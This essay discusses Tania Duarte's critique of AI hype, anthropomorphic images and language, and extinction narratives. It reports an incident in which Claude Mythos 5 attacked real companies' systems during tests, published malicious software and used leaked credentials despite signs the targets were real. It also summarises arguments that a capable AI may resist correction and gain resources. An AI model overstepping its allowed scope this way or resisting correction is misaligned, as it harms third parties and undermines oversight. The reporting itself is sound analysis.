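# Tania Duarte on AI Narratives, Hype and Public Participation

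## Who Tania Duarte is and what she argues

Tania Duarte is the founder of We and AI, a British non-profit that works on public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI). She writes, edits and campaigns about how people talk about AI and picture it. In the familiar stories, AI will save humanity, destroy it, think like a person or arrive no matter what anyone does. Duarte argues that these stories draw attention away from the companies that build AI and the harm it already does, and that people who know AI only through them have little chance of influencing what happens. She wrote many of her texts with co-authors, so much of the argument is equally theirs.

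### From marketing to We and AI

Duarte came to AI from business. According to *Tania Duarte*, her contributor profile at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, she spent 30 years in consultancy, business and marketing management, most recently in technology companies and start-ups. She was chief marketing officer at TPX Impact, a digital consultancy, and head of marketing and communications at FutureLearn, which offers online courses. Inclusion Forum's *Tania Duarte* (2021) also lists retail, leisure and traditional media among the industries she has worked in. She has an MBA and a diploma in digital business leadership.

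She co-founded We and AI in 2020 and in the same year joined the founding editorial board of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer Nature journal. Computer Weekly (2024) gave both dates on naming her one of its rising stars among women in British technology. (She appears as "co-founder" in 2021 and usually as "founder" since.)

Volunteers run We and AI, whose aims have changed over the years. Duarte's 2021 profile focused on getting a wider range of people to build AI and interesting under-represented groups in careers in AI and data. The current description, in Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *We and AI*, an entry in a directory of UK research organisations, focuses on more public input into decisions about "if and how AI is used", above all from people whom those decisions usually leave out and whom automation is most likely to hurt. The word "if" leaves open whether AI should be used at all, whereas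 a campaign for more diverse engineering teams assumes that the product will exist. The directory lists community workshops, research into harm from chatbots, a campaign for public education and Better Images of AI, a free library of alternative pictures.

Most of Duarte's other roles involve both communication and policy. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists her as a lead for the Royal Society of Arts' Responsible AI Network and for a technology and disability group. It also lists her as a member of a working group on data and AI literacy at the IEEE, the engineering standards body. She used to sit on a Turing advisory board on public engagement. *The ethical implications of AI hype* (2024), an editorial she wrote with Barrow, Medina Bakayeva and Peter Smith, introduced a journal collection on exaggeration about AI.

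### What a marketer sees in AI hype

Duarte criticises marketing as someone who has worked in it. In *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, Duarte (2024) drew on her time in start-ups to grant that new products need excitement, which sparks ideas and gives people the energy to build. She objects when promotion leaves people with a false picture of what a system is or, in the worst cases, when someone deliberately misrepresents data and technical results. She uses "AI hype" to mean exaggeration that misrepresents what AI can do. A newspaper that covers AI every day or an engineer who is thrilled with a new model is not hyping AI in this sense, as long as what they tell people is accurate.

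She accepts that other industries may do some of this too. She argues that it is worse in AI because few people know enough to check the claims, technology companies have far more power than the communities their products affect, and new systems have come out faster than rules for them.

Her old profession also shows in what she notices. In *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a UK charity concerned with poverty, Duarte and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia described technology companies' free AI courses as a way to "convert learners into customers". Kherroubi Garcia, who runs the consultancy Kairoi, is her most frequent co-author. In February 2026 the two wrote *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers* for Computer Weekly with Bruna Martins, Elinor Carmi, Mark Wong, Susan Oman, Cinzia Pusceddu, Dylan Orchard, Tim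 Davies and Steph Wright. They reported that 60% of the courses on the government's new AI Skills Hub cost money, including some labelled "free", and described the arrangement as a deceptive funnel. Marketers use "funnel" to mean the steps that lead a person from a free offer to a purchase.

Clea Bourne's contribution to the 2024 collection, *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism*, helps explain why such a background is useful. Bourne argues that AI hype has lasted because promoters use emotions, including fear, strategically. If that is right, correcting the facts addresses only part of the problem, and people who know how promotion affects feelings can help with the rest.

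Duarte's marketing career has limits as a credential, though. It equips her to judge how a claim works on its audience, but whether the claim is true of a particular AI system is a technical question. For that she relies on other people's findings, which can date quickly. In a 2024 essay she took falling share prices and disappointing business returns as signs that the AI bubble might be starting to leak. A year later she and five co-authors wrote of "soaring investments". She is also a campaigner who spreads her own message through pictures, slogans and open letters.

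### What counts as an AI narrative

An AI narrative is a recurring story, image or comparison that people use to understand what AI is and where it is going. Examples include film plots, stock photographs, product names and a chief executive's favourite phrase. Whether or not it is true, a narrative gives people who have never studied AI a way to think about it.

Utopian narratives promise that AI will rescue people or make life better for everyone. In dystopian ones, machines escape human control and wipe people out. In *AI and the power of narratives*, an overview of the JRF series that included Duarte's essay, Ibison described mainstream coverage as clogged with these two extremes, in which AI will "either save or end the world".

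Human-like narratives portray the machine as having a body or a mind. The usual example is a picture of a white humanoid robot above a news story about software, but a name can have the same effect. In *AI's image problem*, Wodecki traces the name "Copilot" from GitHub, a platform for programmers that adopted it in 2021, to the productivity chatbot of GitHub's parent, Microsoft, and then to other companies' products. The name suggests that the software is like a licensed colleague.

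Inevitability narratives present AI's spread as settled. In September 2025, CNBC reported that the finance chief of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had warned that companies slow to embrace AI would "get left behind". *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), by Duarte, Kherroubi Garcia, Anshur, Humfress, Orchard and Wright, cites the report. The warning sounds like a forecast, but it leaves listeners little choice but to adopt AI soon.

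In practice the kinds mix. A superintelligent machine that decides to get rid of humanity is both dystopian and human-like, and if nobody can stop companies from building it, it is also inevitable.

### The argument in six steps

Duarte makes her case across several texts, and its parts depend on one another more than any single text makes clear. Here they are in order.

1. **Most people lack independent knowledge of AI.** The main source is the JRF essay. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia note that Collins Dictionary made "AI" its word of the year for 2023, and reply that hearing about a thing more often is not the same as knowing more about it. The important word is "independent". A government advisory body, the AI Council, had recommended public education about AI in 2021, but the national strategy that followed left those measures out. People who wanted to learn had to rely largely on material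 from companies with something to sell.

2. **Stories and images fill the gap.** The same essay supports this step. Where facts are missing, the two authors argue, people fall back on myth, folklore, art and above all science fiction. They point to a 2023 survey by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, which asked people to choose the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. Some 45% chose the loss of jobs and 34% chose humans losing control of AI. Nobody could choose environmental damage, because it was not on the list. The authors link the answers to common narratives about AI, which is plausible, but the percentages show what people worry about and not where the worry came from.

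3. **Those with money and reach shape the stories.** In the JRF essay this is a point about opportunity: gaps in public knowledge suit anyone who understands the power of narratives and can pay to spread them. Duarte's 2024 essay adds the confident delivery of AI executives and other influential figures. The ten authors of the Computer Weekly article supply a concrete case. All 14 courses in the free foundation part of the government's training scheme came from big US organisations, which in the authors' view have a commercial interest in "controlling how people think about and use AI".

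4. **The stories hide human choices, corporate power and present harm.** For pictures, the relevant text is a statement by the Better Images of AI project, which We and AI runs with BBC Research & Development and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. As the Social Science Research Council's *Better Images of AI* (2023) reproduces it, images of sentient robots "mask the accountability of the humans actually developing the technology", and science-fiction images make it harder to understand the effects AI already has on society and the environment. For words, it is the inevitability paper, whose six authors object to narratives in which technology advances by itself, apart from human activity and interests.

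5. **People who cannot see the choices cannot take part in them.** Duarte wrote in 2024 that hype harms the public by interfering with its "capacity for self-determination", and the inevitability paper has a similar line about narratives that "diminish our agency". The Computer Weekly authors describe a second way to shut people out, which is to present decisions about AI as too complex for the general population. The two call for different remedies, since someone may see perfectly well that there is a choice and still be told to leave it to experts. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, describes how it feels from below: politicians, billionaires and executives set the direction, and everyone else concludes that nothing can be done.

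6. **So public understanding and public power must grow together.** Here the JRF essay is the main text again. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia tie knowledge of AI to "voice, agency, and power", and mention the Home Office's decision to drop a discriminatory algorithm and the government's U-turn on grading A-levels by algorithm during the pandemic as the kind of result an informed public can get. They do not show that public knowledge of AI brought either about. The demand for public education reached ministers in a 2025 open letter, which Davies (2025), in *Open Letter to the UK Government*, introduced, and the inevitability paper sorts the ways in which people already push back.

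Duarte thinks the problem is urgent because it reinforces itself. If the state does not teach people about AI, companies will, and their courses repeat the stories that left people ill-informed in the first place. This can happen without a conspiracy. Some of those involved may mean to mislead and others are only doing ordinary marketing, but people learn much the same thing from both.

Duarte's complaint about hype depends, at least in part, on AI falling short of its promises, because a seller whose system can do everything claimed for it has not exaggerated. Most of steps four to six does not depend on this. A very capable system still has owners who chose what to build, where to use it and who would bear the cost. The public will still overlook those owners if it thinks of AI as a robot with a will of its own, or as something that just happens, like the weather. Rapid progress in AI therefore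 weakens the complaint about hype and, if anything, makes the other part of her case more important.

### Among the critics of hype

Duarte is one of several writers who attack exaggeration about AI. The best known are probably Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and Alex Hanna, a former Google researcher who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna set out to help readers spot hype, expose the exploitation and power grabs behind it, and push back at work and in daily life. Duarte would agree with most of that, and the inevitability paper cites Bender's work twice.

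Duarte differs more from Bender and Hanna in what she contributes and in her approach to institutions and industry. Bender can use linguistics to explain why a chatbot's fluent text gives such a strong illusion of a mind, and Hanna has worked inside a large AI company. Duarte's contribution is more practical: picture libraries, courses, workshops and letters to ministers. She is also more willing to deal with institutions, and even with industry, than her rhetoric might suggest. We and AI counts the regulator Ofcom among its partners, the Better Images library includes a picture from a project that Google DeepMind launched, and she and Kherroubi Garcia want a national strategy made "in collaboration with, not dictated by, technology companies".

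Duarte differs more from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, author of *The Techlash* and a guest editor of the 2024 collection. Weiss-Blatt mainly criticizes talk of AI doom. In a statement that Duarte quotes at length, Weiss-Blatt singles out terms such as "God-like AI" and "Superintelligence" and warns that such exaggeration leads to misguided political decisions. Duarte agrees that alarm about extinction can be another form of hype, and she and Kherroubi Garcia draw on Weiss-Blatt's work when writing about lobbying. But Duarte is at least as worried about companies overselling AI, and she thinks slow regulation is one reason hype does so much damage. A reader could accept everything in Weiss-Blatt's statement and conclude that governments should do less about AI, whereas Duarte wants them to do more, beginning with paying for public education that the companies do not control.

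## How human-like pictures and words hide the people responsible

Most AI is software, which is hard to photograph, so picture editors have usually turned to stock libraries. For years these offered white humanoid robots, glowing brains and touching hands, mostly in blue. When a Google employee said in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, Chubb and Çetin, two advisers to Better Images of AI, noticed pictures of the Terminator across the coverage.

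We and AI set up Better Images of AI in 2021 to give editors an alternative to human-like pictures of AI. BBC Research & Development supplied research, pictures and web development, and the image library opened that December. Human artists make all its images, and anyone can use them for free under a Creative Commons licence.

### Two pictures of AI

The project's advice to editors and artists comes from a 2023 guide by Kanta Dihal and Duarte, who drew on four roundtables and four workshops held in 2022. They ask for honest pictures that show only what a system can do, and for people working with the technology instead of machines that look like people. They also advise editors to ask which kind of AI a story concerns and whether it needs a picture of AI at all, since a picture of a farm may better suit a story about AI in farming. As an example of a poor choice, AI Myths, a website about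 misconceptions, cites an article about AI for small businesses illustrated with R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot.

The guide lists eight things to avoid, including any variation on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. In the fresco, God reaches towards Adam's hand. The stock version usually shows only the two hands, one of them robotic, against a dark blue background. It shows no workplace, company or task, so a reader could not tell from it which AI system or organisation the article was about. Dihal and Duarte object that it makes AI seem god-like and beyond human control, "elevating the AI developer to divine status". The picture therefore flatters the makers more than it hides them, while leaving out anything they might have to answer for.

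The library also has a very different image, Clarote's illustration *Power/Profit*. Wodecki reproduces it with a description of a crowded, brightly coloured scene that works any way up. It shows men in suits around a table, someone in a data centre, people on a production line, and huge hands that control the scenes and hold a phone. The guide's list also includes white men in suits, because such images leave out developers, data labellers and miners. Clarote's illustration shows men in suits alongside other workers, so a viewer can ask who is doing what for whom.

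A picture this busy will not suit every story. Maggie Mustaklem, an Oxford researcher who admires the project, told the Reuters Institute in *What's wrong with the robots?* that none of the project's images worked for a healthcare client. Duarte told Wodecki that some large news outlets had improved a lot, but that bloggers and YouTubers were using AI image generators that reproduce all the old clichés.

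### From the robot to the missing people

The advice is based on the argument that pictures of machines acting alone lead people to think a machine has a will of its own. People then think less about the engineers who designed the machine, the organisation that bought it and the workers who labelled its data. When something goes wrong, they blame the machine, and regulation misses the people who could have prevented the harm.

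The same argument applies to language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, discusses the scholar Placani's warning that human-like descriptions distort judgements of responsibility and trust. After a self-driving car crashes, for instance, people may talk about the car's poor judgement when the developers, the company or the operators are responsible.

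In September 2025 Duarte introduced a session on metaphors at the first Hype Studies Conference, in Barcelona, as part of We and AI's work on a database of AI metaphors. AIhub's *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025) reports that one speaker, the designer Leo Lau, compared AI to a Ouija board. Many hands move the pointer, but everyone feels that it moves by itself. The comparison draws attention to the people who created the data, those who trained the system and those who use it.

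Myra Cheng presented the session's largest body of evidence. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited 12,933 Americans over 12 months of data collection between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They sorted 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. "Tool" and "brain" each accounted for 10%, "search engine" for 9%, and "assistant" and "robot" for 8%. (AIhub lists "thief" among the leading metaphors, but it made up only 0.5%.)

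The researchers measured human-likeness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People were using "computer" and "search engine" less, and "friend" and "teacher" more.

This is good evidence that ordinary people increasingly talk about AI as if it were a person. It cannot show that pictures or marketing caused the change, because millions of people also began talking to chatbots in those months, and getting replies in sentences could have had the same effect. Human-like metaphors were associated with greater trust overall, but not in every group. Women were more likely than men to describe AI in human terms but trusted it less.

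We and AI has also mapped the harm that chatbots do to individual users. Markham, Remfry and colleagues, in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, reviewed research and journalism from 2024 and 2025 and found 13 kinds. Duarte is the contact for the project, and others did the research. Several of the harms plausibly get worse when software behaves like a companion:

- emotional manipulation
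- overdependency and addiction
- damage to real relationships
- harmful ideation and dangerous advice
- physical or psychological harm
- exposure to sexual content
- financial exploitation

The other six could come from a chatbot that nobody mistook for a person: loss of privacy, false information, weaker critical thinking, lost work opportunities, more uniform language and demographic bias. Anthropomorphism is only part of the problem the map describes. The categories are not settled. In a second version, Markham and colleagues list 11, without separate entries for dangerous advice and work opportunities.

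A review of this kind collects reports of harm and cannot show how often it happens or which product feature caused it. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* found growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional and relational harm, but little evidence that particular design features cause it across a population.

### What counts and experiments have found

Research that counts pictures can test whether the press shows machines acting alone. The German press mostly does not. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) analysed 818 images from six print outlets, published in 2019 and 2022/23, and found more human figures than robots. Stock libraries may well be worse than newspapers, and the people pictured are not necessarily the people responsible. A photograph of a patient, for example, does not show who built or bought the diagnostic system. Still, the robot problem is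 smaller in this part of the press than the campaign's examples suggest.

Finding out how pictures affect people takes experiments rather than counts, and few experiments have been done. In one nationally representative survey, images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs did not change support for AI by themselves, but they could when a text also framed the issue. The survey measured support rather than blame, so it leaves Duarte's claim about accountability open, though it does suggest that the words around a picture matter at least as much as the picture.

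The evidence on wording is mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious products, some in human-like terms and some not. Overall, people did not trust the products described in human-like terms more than the others.

The closest test for responsibility is Petersen and Almor's (2025) *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. In it, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended a dangerous cure. In the other, the company created the system and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

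Petersen and Almor conclude that describing the AI as the actor led readers to hold the company less responsible. Their statistical model, which also accounted for experience with AI, supports this (p = 0.036). However, the company's average responsibility score was slightly higher when the AI was the actor (72) than when it was a tool (69). The researchers have good reason not to rely on averages, because the ratings bunched at a few values, but an effect that appears only in the model is a weak basis for a general rule. Readers in both groups held the company more responsible than the AI.

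An earlier experiment, reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), found a shift in responsibility among the humans involved. The paper starts with a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. A Paris collective had selected, printed and sold the image, apparently using code lightly adapted from that of Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who got none of the money. Christie's had told the public that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind".

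The researchers then described a similar case, presenting the AI to some people as an artist's tool and to others as an artist itself. The second description made people see the AI as more human-like and give it more responsibility. They gave the human artist less responsibility, as Duarte's argument would predict, but gave more to the technologist who had developed the AI.

Whom people blame also depends on how much the machine does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the human more than the AI when the AI had little agency, but blamed the AI more when it had a medium amount. In the medium case, including the developer in the scenario slightly lowered the blame on both. This is encouraging for Duarte's side, because it suggests that mentioning the people who built a system is a remedy that doesn't require banning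 any words.

Courts can still hold a company responsible when the public is confused about who is to blame. Air Canada, for example, tried to avoid responsibility for bad advice from its chatbot and lost. Companies are probably more likely to escape responsibility when no case comes to court, or when lawmakers are still deciding who must prevent the harm.

### When mental words are accurate

Some writers want stricter rules. An article in The Conversation (2026) advised against making AI the subject of a sentence when it is a tool, and preferred verbs such as "process" and "calculate" to "imagine" and "create". At the Barcelona session, Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute argued that AI systems do not make decisions, because they have no intentions or inner model of the world.

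But a mental word is sometimes the shortest accurate description of what a system does. If a chess program gives up a knight to trap its opponent's queen, a spectator who thinks it is "trying to win the queen" can predict its next few moves. A complete printout of its calculations would be nearly useless for this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the best way to predict it. Someone can take this stance without believing that the program has feelings.

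This objection has grown stronger since the guide came out. Dihal and Duarte wrote in 2023 that AI technologies "are highly specialised", and quoted a journalism professor who said "the human is always in the loop". Neither is true of the AI agents of 2026, which can work for hours on many kinds of task without a person approving each step. A picture that made such a system look like a pocket calculator would be dishonest by the guide's own standard.

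Duarte's side can reasonably reply that describing behaviour and assigning responsibility are separate tasks. A dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog wanted to bite. Similarly, a writer can say that a chatbot misled a customer and then name the company that deployed it. Naming only the machine is the mistake, whichever verb the writer uses. Writers should still choose mental words carefully, since anyone can check in a log that a model "tried again", whereas "felt desperate" is a guess.

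### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) presented a hard case for both sides. It disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A fuller analysis in September added a fourth incident. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

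In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

This is easy to tell as a story about a machine. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* has a headline in which Claude Mythos 5 "Reportedly Published" the package, and mentions Anthropic and Irregular only in the description. Anthropic's September diagram shows the model as a small, boxy robot under a glass dome, close to the kind of picture Duarte has spent years trying to replace.

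In its July account, Anthropic put much more weight on the people. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend), and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This sounds like what Duarte asks for. But the account was incomplete, and arguably the more comfortable version for a company that sells the model, because a bad connection is easier to repair than bad judgement.

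Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected the July account. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its written reasoning steps. In reruns, stronger hints that the targets were real hardly changed what it did, and only an unmistakable statement made it abandon its original route. Another Claude model, also with an open connection, stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, although reruns suggest this was partly luck. The configuration error made the break-ins possible but does not explain these differences.

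Anthropic described the behaviour as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". These words describe minds, and its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company also admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed.

Yet in this case, describing the model in mental terms led back to a decision people had made. When Anthropic looked into why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, it reported that it had trained two versions of the model. It had chosen the one trained without certain exercises meant to teach a model to accept failure and respect boundaries, largely because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour, but it now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed. An inquiry that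 stopped at the configuration error would have missed the decision to leave them out.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how readers divide the blame. It has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to its staff and records.

A short account can fairly include everyone's part. Irregular and Anthropic ran tests with an internet connection that neither knew was open. Claude Mythos 5 used it to attack real systems and continued despite strong signs that they were real. Anthropic had trained that model without some of the exercises meant to make it stop.

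## Exaggerated promises, extinction warnings and corporate power

In Duarte's usage, hype involves an inaccurate claim about AI, whereas a picture of a robot can mislead people without making any claim about a product. She took up the subject because confident but inaccurate statements from executives and other influential people kept hindering We and AI's efforts to help people think critically about when and how to use AI.

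### When promotion becomes hype

Duarte's definition of hype doesn't require an intention to deceive. If a founder tells investors that her company's software reads X-rays better than radiologists do, and nobody has compared the two, her claim counts as hype even if she believes it.

Duarte considers hype harmful in itself because it interferes with people's ability to decide for themselves. For example, a parent who agrees to an AI tutor based on false claims hasn't made an informed choice, even if the tutor does the child no harm.

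The same is true of a misleading car advertisement, which is why Duarte needs her three aggravating conditions: low public knowledge, unequal power and releases that outpace regulation. A car buyer can take a test drive, go to another dealer and rely on crash-test laws. Someone whose benefits claim goes through an automated system may not know the system exists, usually can't choose a different one, and may find that no regulator has checked it.

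### Different kinds of hype in the 2024 collection

The editorial by Duarte and colleagues opened a collection of about twenty papers in *AI and Ethics*, which the editors sorted into three overlapping themes. Papers on the "landscape" of hype cover its history and extent, with case studies on self-driving cars, law and job losses. Those on its "mechanisms" explain how people produce and spread it. Those on its "manifestations" cover its effects, such as the security risks businesses run when they trust generative AI too much, or how misleading descriptions of autonomous weapons make them harder to regulate.

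*The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* (Markelius, Wright and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes of hype, including human-like design, fear of missing out, careless use of the term "AI" and self-appointed experts. It cites a LinkedIn report in which 40% of staff aged 18 to 26 had exaggerated their knowledge of AI. But the paper defines hype as a worldwide fixation on AI, and leaves aside whether AI deserves it. Hype in this sense could exist even if every advertisement were accurate. The environmental harm the paper describes doesn't depend on false claims, because a data centre uses the same electricity whether or not its products work.

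In *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism*, Clea Bourne describes how users can promote AI themselves. Few people had access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and the excitement about it soon passed. In 2022 the company opened ChatGPT to everybody, and millions of people showed one another what it could do. Much of this was hype in the everyday sense of excited talk, but an accurate report of what the chatbot had written would not be hype in Duarte's sense.

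The evidence on whether newspapers contribute to AI hype is mixed. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US dailies mostly wrote about AI cautiously and concentrated on its present uses. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their tools, as Duarte would expect. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, is more critical of the press. He studied company websites, statements by Silicon Valley figures and *New York Times* articles, and blames chatbot hype on privileged promoters and a media frenzy that reinforced each other.

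### The argument that doom is the other side of hype

Several critics argue that extinction warnings, like advertising, make AI seem more powerful than it is, benefit the companies that build it, and draw attention away from the harm it does now.

The charges about motive and diverted resources come from contributors other than Duarte and Weiss-Blatt. Duarte wrote that some coverage of extreme risks had been sensationalist, and that papers in the collection explored how existential-risk narratives "can be seen as the other side of the hype narrative coin". Weiss-Blatt, in the statement Duarte quotes, borrows a line from the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller about unrealistic threat models leading to wrong responses, but doesn't accuse anyone of warning about AI for profit.

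*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) makes the most developed case. It examines the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses human intelligence, is possible or even inevitable and could wipe out humanity if nobody controls it. It judges that argument by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's three standards for an honest contribution to public discussion, which must be true, sincere and in keeping with accepted norms.

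They argue that AGI rests on a confusion. They say that people, not brains, see, think and understand, so copying how a brain works would not produce an intelligent being. They also question the sincerity of some warnings, pointing to Sam Altman, who warned about AGI while OpenAI was building it and lobbying to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development while apparently investing in an AGI company of his own. The three authors accept that some people who warn about extinction mean it.

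Bourne offers a financial version, which she calls "doomsday hype". Venture capital funding for AI fell steeply in early 2023. Two open letters about the dangers of AI followed that spring, and technology shares then rallied. One market analyst said that if investors expect AI to take over the world, the only protection is "owning the damn robots".

The sequence is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that the letters moved the market. Bourne says the technology industry published them, when they came from two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the money. (She also reports that the S&P 500 index surged by 159% within weeks. It gained about a quarter in the whole of 2023.)

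### Do the warnings distract from present harm?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 from the UK. Some read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present problems or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

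The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harm, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harm by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. People in that experiment thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones.

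A frightening headline does not seem to make readers forget about biased algorithms. But the experiments measured individual opinions after a single short exposure, while critics who talk about distraction are often concerned with how institutions use limited resources, such as a minister's officials or a foundation's budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

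Britain in 2023 is probably the critics' best example of policy being pulled towards speculative future systems. Westerstrand and colleagues report that the government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics that September without announcing it. It had meanwhile set up a Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about "God-like AI". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that American and European policy is being pulled the same way.

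Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for this effect and mostly did not find it. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. The seven philosophers and social scientists conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

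A blog post from the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further by advising readers to generally assume that such claims of distraction are false. That advice is too strong where a budget is fixed. But governments' interest in extinction was brief. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, international conferences focused on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, and policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. Comparing what governments spent on present harms before and after Paris would test the distraction claim better than counting bills.

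### Who gains from the warnings

Safety researchers don't base their argument on how impressive today's products are. As Swoboda and colleagues set it out, the first difficulty is saying exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his wish turned his food to gold. Whatever its goal, a capable system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on, gains resources and keeps the goal unchanged. It may therefore resist when people notice the mistake and try to correct it. If AI has also been speeding up the development of better AI, the system may by then be much better than people at planning and persuasion, and they may fail to stop it. Disaster could also come from a person using AI to help make a biological weapon, even if the AI does as it is told.

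This argument can hold despite the philosophical objection from Westerstrand and colleagues. Even if only a living person can truly understand anything, a system without understanding could still pursue the wrong goal competently, as Claude Mythos 5 did on a small scale when it carried a test into real companies' systems.

The danger also does not have to be likely to be worth discussing. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends this principle against a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The principle is not an estimate of how likely extinction is, and such estimates depend heavily on assumptions that people leave unstated. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews those assumptions.

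Companies may still profit from the warnings. A firm that says its product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and Westerstrand and colleagues suggest that this attracts funding. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in dangerous industries normally play the danger down, as tobacco companies did. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, because a warning about cigarettes does not make them sound more powerful in a way that buyers want. Their better example is from 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. If such warnings were simply good for business, the company would have had little reason to restrict them.

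Many of the people who warn of extinction also oppose the AI companies. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction that leading AI executives signed. In November 2026 it arranged another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" as the firm prepared to go public. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included Max Tegmark, a prominent voice on extinction risk, and Steven Pinker, who had once responded to the idea of a doomsday computer by advising people not to build one. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

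It is hard to see this as promotion for the AI industry. The statement criticizes Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and Westerstrand and colleagues said much the same about Altman. The safety campaigners and the critics of hype therefore agree about the companies' conduct but disagree about whether the danger is real. The companies' motives can't settle that question, because a financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it but isn't evidence that it is false.

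### The 2024 bubble and the 2026 record

Duarte counts promises and warnings as hype only if they misrepresent AI, so the charge depends on what AI can do. In September 2024, she suggested that the AI bubble might be leaking. Besides share prices and disappointing returns, she pointed to signs in a US Census Bureau research report that adoption was lower than expected. She also noted that the consultancy Gartner had predicted that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025, and quoted Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, who said that many AI products "grossly underperform" what their sellers promise.

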